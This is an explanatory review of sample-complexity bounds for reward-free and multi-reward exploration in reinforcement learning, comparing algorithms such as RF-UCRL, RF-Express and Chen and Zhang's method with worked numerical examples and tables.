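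The rewards must make the exit time matter. For a chosen exit time and copy, the agent earns 1 for every step it waits before that time, 1 for leaving correctly, and 1 for arriving at the right copy on schedule. After that it earns ν in the final states. Any mistake before it reaches the copy loses at least 1, so an ε-optimal policy makes one with probability at most ε. If ε is at most 1/5, the policy's value from the exit time onwards must also be within ε/(1 − ε), and so within ¼, of the best possible. From that point, the agent faces the environment of Jin and colleagues with at least three quarters of the episode left. There are H/4 exit times, and data from one don't help with another, so the bound rises to S²AH³/ε².

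Ridel and Cohen's theorem has nearly the same conditions as the earlier one, with 1/5 in place of 1/4. As printed, it requires A ≥ C log₂ S, whereas the earlier theorem requires H ≥ C log₂ S. The A is probably a mistake for H, since the tree must still fit into the episode.

Ridel and Cohen describe their lower bound as the first tight one for this case, to the best of their knowledge. However, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, had already stated a bound with the same rate. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to infer an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. Their lower bound for reward-free exploration is of order

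H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

Exploring for one known reward takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes. Dividing the bound for every reward by this one gives an overhead of 1 + S/log(1/δ), which shrinks as the required confidence rises. With 1,000 states and all constants set to one, the overhead is about 335 for δ = 0.05 and about 73 for δ = 10⁻⁶. It shrinks because greater confidence adds the same number of episodes to both bounds, which is a smaller proportional increase for the larger bound. The usual statement that the overhead equals S ignores the logarithm.

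Lazzati and colleagues also prove the same lower bound for a task in which the agent only has to estimate, for any reward, how far an expert's policy falls short of the best possible value. The factor of S therefore appears even when the agent doesn't have to produce a policy.

The table below compares the four rates and gives their values in the running example, where S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.2. Known algorithms match all four rates up to logarithmic factors when ε is small enough.

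| Transitions | One known reward | Every reward | Example, one reward | Example, every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | SAH²/ε² | S²AH²/ε² | 25 million | 25 billion |
| May change from step to step | SAH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε² | 250 million | 250 billion |

The last figure is 2.5 × 10¹¹ episodes of ten transitions each. If the agent spreads its visits evenly, it gets about 25 million samples from each of the 100,000 transition distributions, compared with 25,000 for one known reward. If all 1,000 next states were equally likely, each would appear about 25,000 times in the larger sample, with a standard deviation of about 158, so the typical error in its estimated probability would be about 0.6 per cent. In the smaller sample, each would appear only about 25 times, and the typical error would be about 20 per cent.

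These figures illustrate the rate, but the proofs do not show that they are minimums for an environment this small. With 1,000 states, the largest tree that fits has 128 copies, and Jin and colleagues' argument then needs episodes of at least 16 steps. With ten actions, their method of finding patterns that overlap little enough also needs about 8,000 states.

### What the proof relies on

The proof uses rewards that assign values to the final states in patterns with no regularity, chosen to separate one candidate from another. Simpler rewards can require far fewer samples. In the example with 100 next states and 10,000 samples, suppose that every possible reward pays 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.001, and the largest of the 100 errors is typically about 0.003. Even that is smaller than the standard error of 0.005 for one fixed reward that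 pays in half of the states.

The proof also needs the same dataset to work for a vast number of rewards. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could avoid the factor of S if there were only one reward, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. Li and colleagues later showed that it can, with an algorithm that needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes when ε is small enough. So hiding the reward does not by itself add the factor of S. For M rewards, Chen and Zhang adapt the construction to give a lower bound in which the smaller of log M and S replaces the extra S.

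Finally, the proof uses random, dense transitions, where a single action can lead to a large share of all the states with nearly equal probability. With four equally likely next states instead of 100, the worst reward would need only about twice as much data as a fixed one, instead of 64 times as much. If an action taken in a given state always led to the same next state, a single try would show the agent where it leads, which would be enough for every reward.

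## Which exploration methods reach the lower bound?

RF-Express, an algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2020, reaches the lower bound of S²AH³/ε² episodes, up to constant and logarithmic factors, in environments whose transitions may change from step to step.

Good exploration needs a plan, because random actions can miss large parts of an environment. Kaufmann and colleagues ran experiments in a corridor of 31 states, where the agent starts in the middle and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that always heads right reaches the right end about 70 per cent of the time. An agent that picks directions at random reaches it in about one episode in 2,500.

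Theorists have developed two main kinds of exploration method. The agent can learn a way to reach each state and then visit them all, or it can go wherever its model of the environment is least certain.

### Learning to reach every state

Jin and colleagues turn exploration into a series of single-reward problems. For each problem, their algorithm picks one state and one step of the episode, then sets the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is its probability of being in the state at that step, so any good single-reward learner will learn to reach it. Jin and colleagues use EULER, an optimistic algorithm that Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019. They run it for a fixed number of episodes and keep every policy it plays.

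The artificial reward doesn't indicate which action to take at the target, so the algorithm changes each of these policies to choose among all actions with equal probability there. It repeats the procedure for every state and step, which takes SH separate runs (10,000 in the running example), and pools all the policies.

The agent then collects the data it will plan with, drawing a policy at random from the pool before each episode. When exploration ends, it estimates the transitions from its counts and plans with them, as in the basic method.

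To decide which hard-to-reach states the agent can leave out, Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with at least a threshold probability. They set the threshold at ε/(2SH²), which is one in a million in the running example. At each of the H steps, at most S states fall below it, and bad estimates in one of them can distort the value by at most H. All the insignificant states together therefore add at most

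H × S × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2

to the error in any policy's value.

The algorithm guarantees that, at any step, no policy takes an action in a significant state more than 2SAH times as often as the data collection does. Let p be the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state at that step. The policies that EULER learned for that state and step reach it with probability at least p/2 on average, and then choose each action with probability 1/A. These policies make up 1/(SH) of the pool, so a random policy from the pool takes any given action there with probability at least p/(2SAH). No policy can take that action with probability greater than p, which gives the factor of 2SAH.

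In the running example, this coverage ratio is 200,000. If the best policy for reaching a state gets there in half of its episodes, the data contain each action in that state at least once per 400,000 episodes on average. A state that is 100 times harder to reach may appear in the data 100 times less often, but errors there also matter 100 times less.

Using EULER matters because its error bound shrinks when the best achievable value is small. Suppose the best policy reaches a target with probability p. To find a policy that reaches it with probability at least p/2, a learner with an ordinary guarantee needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/p², while EULER needs a number proportional to 1/p. Since p can be as small as ε/(2SH²), building the pool with an ordinary guarantee would take on the order of S⁴AH⁶/ε² episodes. With EULER, it takes S⁴AH⁷/ε, which grows only as 1/ε and so counts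 as burn-in. Collecting the data takes a further S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, which is the main term of the bound.

The main term matches the lower bound in S, A and ε but exceeds it by a factor of H². The burn-in term is also very large. Each of the SH runs has to learn to navigate the same environment from scratch, and the final dataset includes none of their episodes.

### Exploring where the model is least certain

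Kaufmann and colleagues avoid separate targets. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper bound on how wrong its value estimates could be, and always explores where that bound is largest. Without discounting and in slightly simplified form, the bound is

Eₕ(s, a) = the smaller of H and H√(2β/n) + (average of the largest Eₕ₊₁ over the estimated next states),

where n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h. The square root limits the error that enters at this step, and the average carries back the errors from later steps. The quantity β is about S + log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors. The S is there because the bound has to hold for every reward.

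With high probability, E bounds the error in the agent's value estimate for every policy under every reward simultaneously. In each state, the agent takes the action with the largest E instead of maximizing a reward. It stops exploring when E at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. When it then receives a reward, its value estimates for the optimal policy and for the policy it returns are each off by at most ε/2, so the returned policy's value is within ε of optimal.

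This rule is much older than the term "reward-free exploration". In 1994, Claude-Nicolas Fiechter published an algorithm for learning one reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues noticed that it explores in almost the same way as their RF-UCRL. Fiechter rounded the error bounds to whole multiples of a small number, because his proof counted how many times a bound had to fall. He also used a smaller confidence term, without the S. Kaufmann and colleagues believe this term is too small to guarantee a valid bound, because Fiechter's proof does not account for all the events that could go wrong. His stated sample complexity was S²A/((1 − γ)⁷ε³), where γ is the discount factor. The new analysis of RF-UCRL gives S²AH⁴/ε² with no burn-in term.

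In the corridor experiment, RF-UCRL explored all 31 states, and its value estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an agent that used a simulator to sample every state and action equally. BPI-UCRL, a variant that could see the reward (1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere), mostly visited states on the right side and reduced its error fastest. Kaufmann and colleagues proved the same sample complexity for both algorithms, so their theorems do not show the advantage BPI-UCRL had in the experiment. They left the algorithm of Jin and colleagues out of the comparison because its theorem does not specify the constants needed to run it.

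RF-UCRL is still a factor of H above the lower bound. To remove it, Ménard and colleagues changed how the errors add up. RF-Express uses the quantity

Wₕ(s, a) = the smaller of H and 15H²β/n + (1 + 1/H) × (average of the largest Wₕ₊₁ over the estimated next states).

The bonus now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n because W tracks the square of the error, and the error of an average shrinks as 1/√n. The algorithm takes the square root only once, at the start of the episode. With high probability, every value estimate at that point is within 3e√W + W of the true value, where e is about 2.718. The agent explores by choosing the action with the largest W and stops when this bound is at most ε/2.

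A rough calculation shows where the factor of H goes. If K episodes spread their visits evenly, each state and action receives n = K/(SA) samples at each step. Setting β to S and dropping constants, the two methods bound the total error by

- RF-UCRL: H steps × H√(S/n) = √(H⁴S²A/K)
- RF-Express: √(H steps × H²S/n) = √(H³S²A/K).

Setting each expression equal to ε gives the two sample complexities.

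RF-Express can add squares because the variances along an episode sum to at most H², as in the single-reward case. Without a reward, the agent cannot estimate the individual variances that MVP uses in its bonuses, but Ménard and colleagues show that the limit on their sum, which holds for every reward, is enough.

The change also affects where the agent goes. When the number of visits to a state-action pair rises from 100 to 400, a 1/√n bonus halves, while a 1/n bonus falls to a quarter, so the agent moves on sooner to less familiar places. Ménard and colleagues relate W to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole episodes in the agent's model and in the real environment. Under this interpretation, RF-Express chooses the policy whose episodes its model might predict worst.

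### One run with a changing reward

Ridel and Cohen return to the idea of building an exploration policy first, but replace the thousands of separate runs with one. To see what they aim for, suppose the agent already knew the transitions and could choose how often to visit each state and action at each step. Writing μₕ(s, a) for these frequencies, they would have it maximize

Σ log μₕ(s, a)

over all states, actions and steps. This is called a log-barrier objective. The logarithm falls without limit as a frequency approaches zero, so the best solution cannot neglect anything the agent is able to reach.

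The solution μ⋆ has a useful property. For every policy π with visit frequencies μ^π,

Σ μ^πₕ(s, a)/μ⋆ₕ(s, a) ≤ SAH.

If the agent replaced a small share of its episodes with episodes of π, the objective would change at a rate equal to the left side of the inequality minus the right side. That rate cannot be positive, because μ⋆ is the best solution. Jin and colleagues bound each coverage ratio separately, whereas this inequality bounds their sum.

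A robot stands in a hall with two exits. Turning left always leads to the left room, while turning right leads to the right room with probability 0.1 and to the left room otherwise. Each room offers only one action, so there are four combinations of location and action to cover. If the robot turns right half of the time, the sum for a policy that always turns right is 1/0.5 + 0.1/0.05 + 0.9/0.95, or about 4.9. The log-barrier solution turns right about 66 per cent of the time, which makes the sum about 4 whether the policy always turns right or always turns left.

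In reality the agent doesn't know the transitions, so it cannot solve this problem directly. Li and colleagues approached a similar objective through many rounds of optimization. According to Ridel and Cohen, they had to modify the logarithm to keep it well behaved near zero, which greatly increased the number of rounds. Ridel and Cohen instead give the agent a reward of

1/(c + number of visits so far)

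for each state, action and step, and update it after every episode. The slope of log μ is 1/μ, so this reward approximates the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The constant c is of order SH² and keeps the reward small where the agent has hardly been.

The reward changes from episode to episode, so the agent needs an online learning algorithm, which can perform well despite these changes. Ridel and Cohen use online mirror descent, which shifts the planned visit frequencies towards the current reward but penalizes large shifts. It considers only frequencies consistent with the transitions seen so far. The exploration policy is the average of all the policies it plays. Building this policy takes about S²AH⁴/ε episodes, and the agent then follows it for another S²AH³/ε² episodes to collect data.

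The resulting policy satisfies the coverage inequality, up to logarithmic factors, for every state, action and step it visits often enough. No policy makes more than about ε/H visits per episode to all the others combined. Each visit can change the value by at most H, so together these visits change it by at most about ε.

Planning also differs from the basic method in that the agent subtracts a penalty from each action's reward plus estimated future value. The penalty is larger where the agent has less data. This is the reverse of optimism, because the agent can't learn any more after exploration ends, and an unfamiliar action may look good only because of luck in the data. In the earlier example with 100 next states, a penalty of 0.04 would have stopped the agent from choosing the overestimated action. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the loss depends only on how well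 the data cover the path of the best policy.

Ridel and Cohen say their bound for reward-free exploration is looser than the one for RF-Express, and they include it for completeness. Their method improves on earlier ones when the agent prepares for a finite list of rewards.

### Why maximum entropy came out worse

An older proposal is to spread visits as evenly as possible. In 2018, Hazan and colleagues gave an algorithm that seeks the policy whose state visits have maximum entropy, a standard measure of evenness. Jin and colleagues calculated that the number of samples this approach would need to guarantee coverage grows as S⁵.

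The objective in their calculation is a log barrier, the average over states of the logarithm of the visit frequency, rather than the entropy itself. By their account, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues comes within an error η of the best possible average after about S²A/η³ episodes, leaving out the discount factor. Each state has a weight of only 1/S in this average. With 1,000 states, reducing the visit frequency of one state by a factor of 4,000 lowers the average by only log(4,000)/1,000, or about 0.008. A policy within 0.01 of the best average may therefore collect almost no data on some state. To rule this out, η must be about 1/S, which raises the number of episodes to about S⁵A.

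Ridel and Cohen cite this result as showing that maximum-entropy exploration requires S⁵ samples, but Jin and colleagues claimed only that S⁵ samples are enough, and wrote that a sharper analysis might be possible. Ridel and Cohen's own work suggests that the objective does not cause the high sample requirement. Their guarantee allows the average logarithm to fall short by about log T, where T is the number of episodes in the online run, which is far more than 1/S. Their policy still covers the environment because they derive coverage from the online learner's performance rather than from the value of the objective.

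*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) later reduced the sample complexity of maximizing visit entropy to SAH²/ε². This is at least a factor of S below the lower bound for reward-free exploration, so spreading visits evenly is easier than preparing for every reward. However, ε here measures the shortfall in entropy, and a small shortfall does not ensure a small loss of reward.

### When an episode's total reward is at most 1

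Zhang and colleagues' method reaches the lower bound in a different setting, where transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Its bound of S²A/ε² episodes depends on H only through logarithmic factors.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm builds on R-MAX, a 2002 method that treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. The agent receives an artificial reward of 1 for each visit to an unknown pair and 0 for a known one. Their algorithm does this in stages and halves the required number of visits each time. Pairs that remain unknown after a stage are hard for any policy to visit often, so they need fewer samples.

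This scheme can go wrong if, at each step, the agent has a tiny chance of falling into a trap state, where it stays until the episode ends. In a long episode, the expected number of visits to the trap can be large even though most datasets contain none. Zhang and colleagues therefore count visits only up to a limit Z, which gets smaller in later stages. For planning, they add an artificial end state, and each visit to a pair from a given stage sends the agent there with probability 1/Z. This limits the effect of repeated visits without requiring the planner to count them.

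For rewards of up to 1 per step, replacing ε with ε/H turns the theorem's bound into S²AH²/ε², which matches the lower bound for transitions that stay the same from step to step. The theorem doesn't directly cover transitions that change, but it can be applied to them by treating each state at each step as a separate state. This replaces S with SH and gives S²AH⁴/ε², which is H times what RF-Express needs.

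The bound of Zhang and colleagues is most useful when the reward is rare, such as a single point for reaching a goal. Such a reward already totals at most 1, so ε needs no conversion. Their bound is S²A/ε² episodes if the transitions do not change, while RF-Express guarantees success after S²AH³/ε² episodes, as it does for any other reward.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the upper bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step, without constants or logarithms. The last two columns use the running example, with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2. In all but the last row, transitions can change from step to step.

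| Method | Main term | Burn-in term | Main term in the example | Burn-in in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX without a reward, analysed by Jin and colleagues | S²AH¹¹/(δε³) | none | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² | S⁴AH⁷/ε | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| RF-UCRL, Kaufmann and colleagues | S²AH⁴/ε² | none | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0 |
| RF-Express, Ménard and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | none | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |
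| Li and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²² |
| Ridel and Cohen | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH⁴/ε | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Zhang and colleagues, same transitions at every step | S²AH²/ε² | none | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0 |

The R-MAX figure assumes a failure probability of δ = 0.05. Ridel and Cohen give the burn-in term for Li and colleagues' method only for finite lists of rewards. The term is probably similar for all rewards, because the exploration stage is the same.

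The burn-in terms change the ranking at moderate accuracy. The main term for Jin and colleagues is 100 times that of RF-Express, but at ε = 0.2 their burn-in term is 20 million times their main term. The main term is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/(S²H²), which is 10⁻⁸ on a total reward of up to 10. Their full bound at ε = 0.2 is only about five times smaller than R-MAX's, although it grows much more slowly as ε shrinks. For Ridel and Cohen, the burn-in term is twice the main term at ε = 0.2, and the two are equal at ε = 1/H, or 0.1.

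Burn-in terms also affect how much more exploration it takes to prepare for every reward. Dividing the full bound of Jin and colleagues by the 250 million episodes for one known reward gives a factor of about two trillion at ε = 0.2, instead of 1,000. The claim that the factor is S at such accuracies therefore depends on having algorithms without burn-in terms for both problems. RF-Express is such an algorithm for every reward, and its theorem covers every ε up to 1. The revised MVP algorithm is one for a single reward.

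RF-Express has no burn-in term, but its guarantee still requires very many episodes. Its theorem multiplies the main term by 5587e⁶ and by the square of a logarithm. In the running example with δ = 0.05, these factors together equal about four billion, which raises the number of episodes needed for the guarantee from 2.5 × 10¹¹ to about 10²¹.

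## How far does the cost fall when the possible rewards are limited?

Preparing for a list of M rewards takes about log M times as many episodes as learning for one, as long as the list does not depend on the data. In the running example, a list of 1,000 rewards multiplies the exploration by about 7, while preparing for every reward multiplies it by 1,000. If ε is small enough, it makes almost no difference whether the agent sees the list while it explores.

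### Hiding a single reward

Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent can avoid the factor of S if there is only one reward, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

Knowing the reward in advance doesn't reduce the number of samples the agent needs to estimate an average over next states, because it can compute that average from its records afterwards. In the earlier example with 100 next states and 10,000 samples, the standard error for a fixed reward is 0.005 whether the agent learns the reward before the first sample or after the last one. Knowing the reward in advance could also help the agent choose where to explore. This helps a great deal in some environments, such as the hall with two corridors, but not in the environments that are hardest for one known reward, where the agent has to test everything anyway.

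Zhang and colleagues, who proposed task-agnostic exploration, gave the first positive answer in 2020. Their algorithm, UCBZero, is a version of an earlier single-reward algorithm with the reward set to zero, and they derived the same bound as for the earlier algorithm, SAH⁵/ε² episodes. They concluded that an agent that only explores can learn as fast as one that also tries to collect reward. But this bound is H² times the optimum for one known reward, so it doesn't rule out a difference in how fast the two agents can learn. Its proof also turned out to contain an error.

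With a limited set of possible rewards, Li and colleagues later matched the optimal number of episodes for a known reward, SAH³/ε², when ε is small enough. Not knowing the reward therefore adds nothing to the main term, and the extra factor of S in reward-free exploration comes from having to be right about all rewards at once.

For the algorithm of Li and colleagues, the main term exceeds the burn-in term only when ε is below 1/(SAH)³, which is 10⁻¹⁵ in the running example. With the smaller burn-in term of Ridel and Cohen, the total exploration is 1 + SHε times the amount needed for one known reward. This overhead is about 2 at ε = 0.0001 and 101 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.2 it is 2,001, so the agent would explore less by running RF-Express, which prepares it for every reward with an overhead of 1,000.

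A better guarantee is available at moderate accuracy if the transitions stay the same at every step. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) studies weighted mixtures of rewards, but its algorithm also handles a single hidden reward. For a single hidden reward, it needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH²/ε episodes, or 5 billion in the running example. In the same setting, preparing for one known reward takes 25 million episodes, and preparing for every reward takes 25 billion.

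These gaps at moderate accuracy may come from the proofs, since no lower bound in these works shows that hiding a single reward requires more exploration. Chen and Zhang list removing the burn-in term for hidden rewards as an open problem.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose the agent wants to estimate the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 over the next states of one action. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the average of n samples is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). With M functions fixed in advance, the sum of these chances, called a union bound, stays below δ if

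n ≥ log(2M/δ)/(2t²).

For t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, one function takes about 4,600 samples, 1,000 functions take about 13,200, and a million take about 21,900. Going from one function to a million multiplies the number of samples by less than five, because having M functions only adds log M to the logarithm already present for one function.

The number of samples needed eventually stops growing with M. Suppose the action can lead to 100 next states. Among functions with values between 0 and 1, the largest error always occurs for a function that is 1 on some subset of those states and 0 elsewhere. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and putting M = 2¹⁰⁰ into the same formula gives about 91,000 samples. Those samples are enough for every function with values between 0 and 1, so longer lists need no more data. The logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69, and it grows in proportion to the number of next states, which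 gives the factor of S in reward-free exploration. The extra factor for M rewards is therefore the smaller of log M and S, up to constants.

In an MDP, each reward has one optimal value function per step, and the agent has to estimate its average accurately for every state and action, which makes MSAH averages in total. The theorems omit the resulting log(SAH) along with other logarithms.

The union bound works only for functions fixed before the agent draws the samples. The optimal value functions of a fixed list of rewards meet this condition, but the value function of a policy learned from the samples does not, which is why the proof for UCBZero fails.

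### Algorithms for a hidden list

UCBZero keeps a score for every state, action and step, and always takes the action with the highest score. All scores start at H. After each visit, the algorithm moves the score towards the best score in the next state plus a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. Actions that lead to rarely visited states therefore keep high scores. After exploration, the agent replays its records in the original order, once per task, with that task's rewards added and the bonuses halved. Each pass produces one policy per episode, and the agent returns one of them at random.

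Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores from the exploration phase bound the error of the value estimates for every task. The bonus contains log M, from a union bound over M tasks, which leads to a bound of SAH⁵ log M/ε² episodes. They note that the number of tasks is small in many applications. For instance, a robot that has to learn to reach any state at any step has SH tasks, or 10,000 in the running example, and log 10,000 is only about 9.

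Wu and colleagues found the error. One step of the proof averages the value function of the agent's current policy over next states recorded in earlier episodes, then applies an inequality that requires each term to have mean zero given the past. But the agent computed that policy from the same records, so the terms may not meet this requirement. Their suggested repair covers all possible value functions and raises the bound to S²AH⁵ log M/ε². In the running example with a single reward, the bound rises from 25 billion episodes to 25 trillion, which is 100 times what RF-Express needs for every reward. Later comparison tables, including those of Chen and Zhang and Wang, still list the original bound.

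Zhang and colleagues also derived a bound that doesn't depend on M, for when the agent receives each reward in full. A reward consists of HSA numbers, and they divide the range of each number into small intervals. Two rewards whose numbers fall into the same intervals are similar enough to share a policy, so the agent needs only one policy for each combination of intervals. The logarithm of the number of combinations is proportional to HSA. Substituting this logarithm for log M gives a bound of S²A²H⁶/ε².

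This bound has the same S² factor as other bounds that cover every reward, but it exceeds the bound for RF-Express by a factor of AH³, or 10,000 in the running example. The excess arises partly because the argument divides up the set of rewards, each described by HSA numbers, instead of the set of functions that the agent averages over next states, each described by only S numbers. The error in the original proof also affects this argument.

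Li and colleagues reach the optimal main term for hidden lists without building on UCBZero, and so do Ridel and Cohen. Both state their results for lists whose length M is at most polynomial in S, A and H, so the other logarithmic factors absorb log M. For longer lists, one can divide the failure probability δ by M. Ridel and Cohen's bound contains the cube of log(SAH/(δε)). With δ = 0.05, this cube becomes about 3 times as large for 1,000 rewards and about 6 times as large for a million. It multiplies both the burn-in term and the main term, so the restriction to small ε remains.

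Zhang and colleagues also proved a lower bound of SAH² log M/ε², but for agents that only receive random samples of the rewards. In their proof, every action leads to each state with equal probability, and the agent knows this from the start, so it only has to estimate M noisy rewards. An agent given the full rewards could plan perfectly in this environment without any data. So in 2020 it was still unknown whether such an agent needs the factor of log M.

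### Exploring with the list in view

If the agent knows the list of possible rewards from the start, it can avoid a burn-in term. Chen and Zhang's algorithm works in phases.

Each phase begins with K learning episodes. The agent keeps one shared model of the transitions, built from the learning episodes of all phases so far. Before each episode, it uses this model to compute an optimistic value function for each of the M rewards, as MVP does, and the policy that looks best under that function. It then draws one reward at random according to a set of weights and follows that reward's policy. It also keeps a record of the other policies.

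Next, the agent takes the K policies it has just followed, runs each one eight more times, and uses these new episodes only to check its estimates. Reusing the learning data would make the policies look better than they are, because the policies depend on that data. The new episodes are independent of the policies, so the agent can treat each policy as fixed. This avoids the mistake in the proof for UCBZero without covering all possible value functions.

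The agent evaluates every recorded policy on the fresh data with the cautious rule

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + n/(n + 1) × (average of Vₕ₊₁ over the fresh next states),

where n is the number of fresh samples for that state, action and step. With 99 samples, the rule reduces the estimated future reward by 1 per cent. For combinations with too few visits, it counts no future reward at all. An estimate in a single phase may still come out too high, but overestimates cannot accumulate over many phases. Chen and Zhang point out that demanding a safe estimate in every phase could take far more samples.

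Finally, the agent updates the weights. For each reward, it multiplies the weight by

exp((optimistic estimate − cautious estimate)/H).

With H = 10, a gap of 5 between the two estimates increases a reward's weight by 65 per cent, and a gap of 1 increases it by 11 per cent. If these gaps lasted for five phases, the ratio of the agent's chance of choosing the first reward to its chance of choosing the second would grow about sevenfold. After L phases, the agent returns a policy for each reward, picked at random from all the policies it computed for that reward.

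These weights produce the factor of log M. Give every reward a starting weight of 1 and leave out the rescaling that turns weights into probabilities. If the gaps of one reward add up to G, its weight grows to e^(G/H), so the average weight is at least e^(G/H)/M. In each phase, the average weight grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 4g/H, where g is the average gap under the current weights. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of phases gives

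average gap of the worst reward ≤ 4 × (average of g over the phases) + H log M/L,

up to a term for the failure probability. The agent explores most for the rewards with the largest weights, so g shrinks as it learns. The last term falls to ε after L = H log M/ε phases. A standard analysis of such weights would require L to grow as H²/ε², and avoiding this is one of the main technical steps in the proof.

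Each phase needs about SAH²/ε learning episodes. In the running example with 1,000 rewards, this means about 345 phases of 5 million episodes, leaving out the factor of nine for the fresh runs. Multiplying the two expressions gives the theorem's bound,

SAH³ log M/ε²,

for every ε up to H and with no burn-in term.

Chen and Zhang tested the algorithm in random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. They compared it with four algorithms that explore without seeing the rewards, including those of Jin and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen. With 16 rewards, Chen and Zhang's algorithm was the first to bring the average error on the worst reward down to 0.1, after 2,048 episodes. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues did better at two larger episode counts. When the number of rewards rose from 4 to 128, the number of episodes needed to reach this error rose from about 1,240 to 3,153,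 a factor of 2.5, while the logarithm of the number of rewards rose by a factor of 3.5. However, such small random environments are far from the worst case, and the comparison leaves out RF-Express.

### How long the list must be before the factor reaches S

Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound of

SAH³ min(log M, S)/ε²

under certain conditions on the parameters. This answers the question from 2020, because the agent here knows the rewards exactly and the transitions are the only unknown.

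The simulator version of the argument in Wang's paper shows where the logarithm comes from. An action leads to one of d outcomes with unknown probabilities, and each reward equals 1 on some subset of the outcomes. Policies for all 2^d subsets reveal the probabilities, much as in the proof for every reward. Ten outcomes require 1,024 rewards, and each additional outcome doubles that number. A list of M rewards can therefore force the agent to learn the probabilities of about log₂M outcomes, up to a limit set by the number of states in the environment. Wang's proof needs at least 128 outcomes, and so at least 2¹²⁸ rewards (about 3 × 10³⁸). For shorter lists it gives only the single-reward bound, so it doesn't prove that 1,000 rewards take more data than 10.

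The table applies the upper bounds to the running example, where one known reward takes 250 million episodes.

| Rewards in the list | Factor | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 576 million |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.5 billion |
| e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴ | 1,000 | 250 billion |

Preparing for a list of M rewards takes as much exploration as preparing for every reward only when log M reaches S, which in this example takes about 10⁴³⁴ rewards. For lists at least that long, RF-Express is the better choice.

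Ordinary families of rewards are much smaller than this. There are about 166 million ways to choose three of the 1,000 states as goals, and the factor for all of them together is about 19. But if any set of states can be the goal, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rewards and the factor is 693, close to the maximum.

There are 2^b descriptions of b bits, so the logarithmic factor for a list of every reward with such a description is about 0.69b. The factor reaches 1,000 at 1,443 bits, or about 180 characters of plain text. If designers agree on a language for rewards before exploration starts, they can study the data and then choose any reward with a short description. The exploration needed is proportional to the maximum description length they allow.

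These figures include only episodes, not computation. Chen and Zhang's algorithm computes M policies before every learning episode, which is infeasible for lists this long.

### Weighted mixtures of known rewards

The factor of log M does not depend on how similar the rewards are. A list with a million copies of one reward counts as a million rewards, although one policy would serve them all. Chen and Zhang leave open whether a better measure could replace the number of rewards. Mixtures of m known rewards require such a measure because there are infinitely many possible mixtures.

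Wu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how they weigh a steady ride against fast acceleration. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For environments whose transitions stay the same at every step, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues prepares for all mixtures in about

min(m, S) × SAH³/ε²

episodes, plus a burn-in term. It explores without using the component rewards at all.

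The factor of m comes from covering the possible weights with a finite grid, which is enough because the same policy works for two mixtures with nearly the same weights. A grid with 100 possible values for each of ten weights has at most 100¹⁰ points. The logarithm of this number, 10 × log 100, is proportional to the number of weights, which gives the factor of m. Wu and colleagues also stated a lower bound with the same factor of min(m, S), which suggested that preparing for mixtures is far harder than preparing for the m rewards separately.

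For agents with a simulator, Wang proved in November 2026 that it is not. The number of queries needed for all mixtures is

SAH³ min(S, log(em))/ε²

up to logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε, where H stands for 1/(1 − γ) and log(em) is 1 + log m. The upper bound holds for every ε up to H, and the matching lower bound for ε up to H/4096. A variant of the lower bound uses only the m separate rewards and, for a fixed number of actions, has the same dependence on m. In this setting, serving every mixture therefore costs no more than serving the list, apart from constants and the other logarithms.

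The proof replaces the grid of weights with a much smaller set of rewards. Any mixture can be approximated by drawing one of its components at random 530 times, with probability equal to its weight, and averaging the draws. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 state-action pairs. At any given pair, the average differs from the mixture by more than 0.1 with probability at most about 1 in 20,000, so the chance of a difference that large at one or more pairs is at most one half. Every mixture must therefore lie within 0.1 of some plain average of 530 components at every pair, however large m is. There are at most m⁵³⁰ such averages, a number whose logarithm is 530 × log m. For a million components this is about 7,300, while the logarithm for a grid of weights is at least of the order of a million.

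Finding an ε-optimal policy requires a finer approximation, with an error of about ε/H. The number of draws grows as the inverse square of that error, so a single union bound over all the averages would add a factor of H²/ε². In the running example, that factor is 2,500, which is larger than S.

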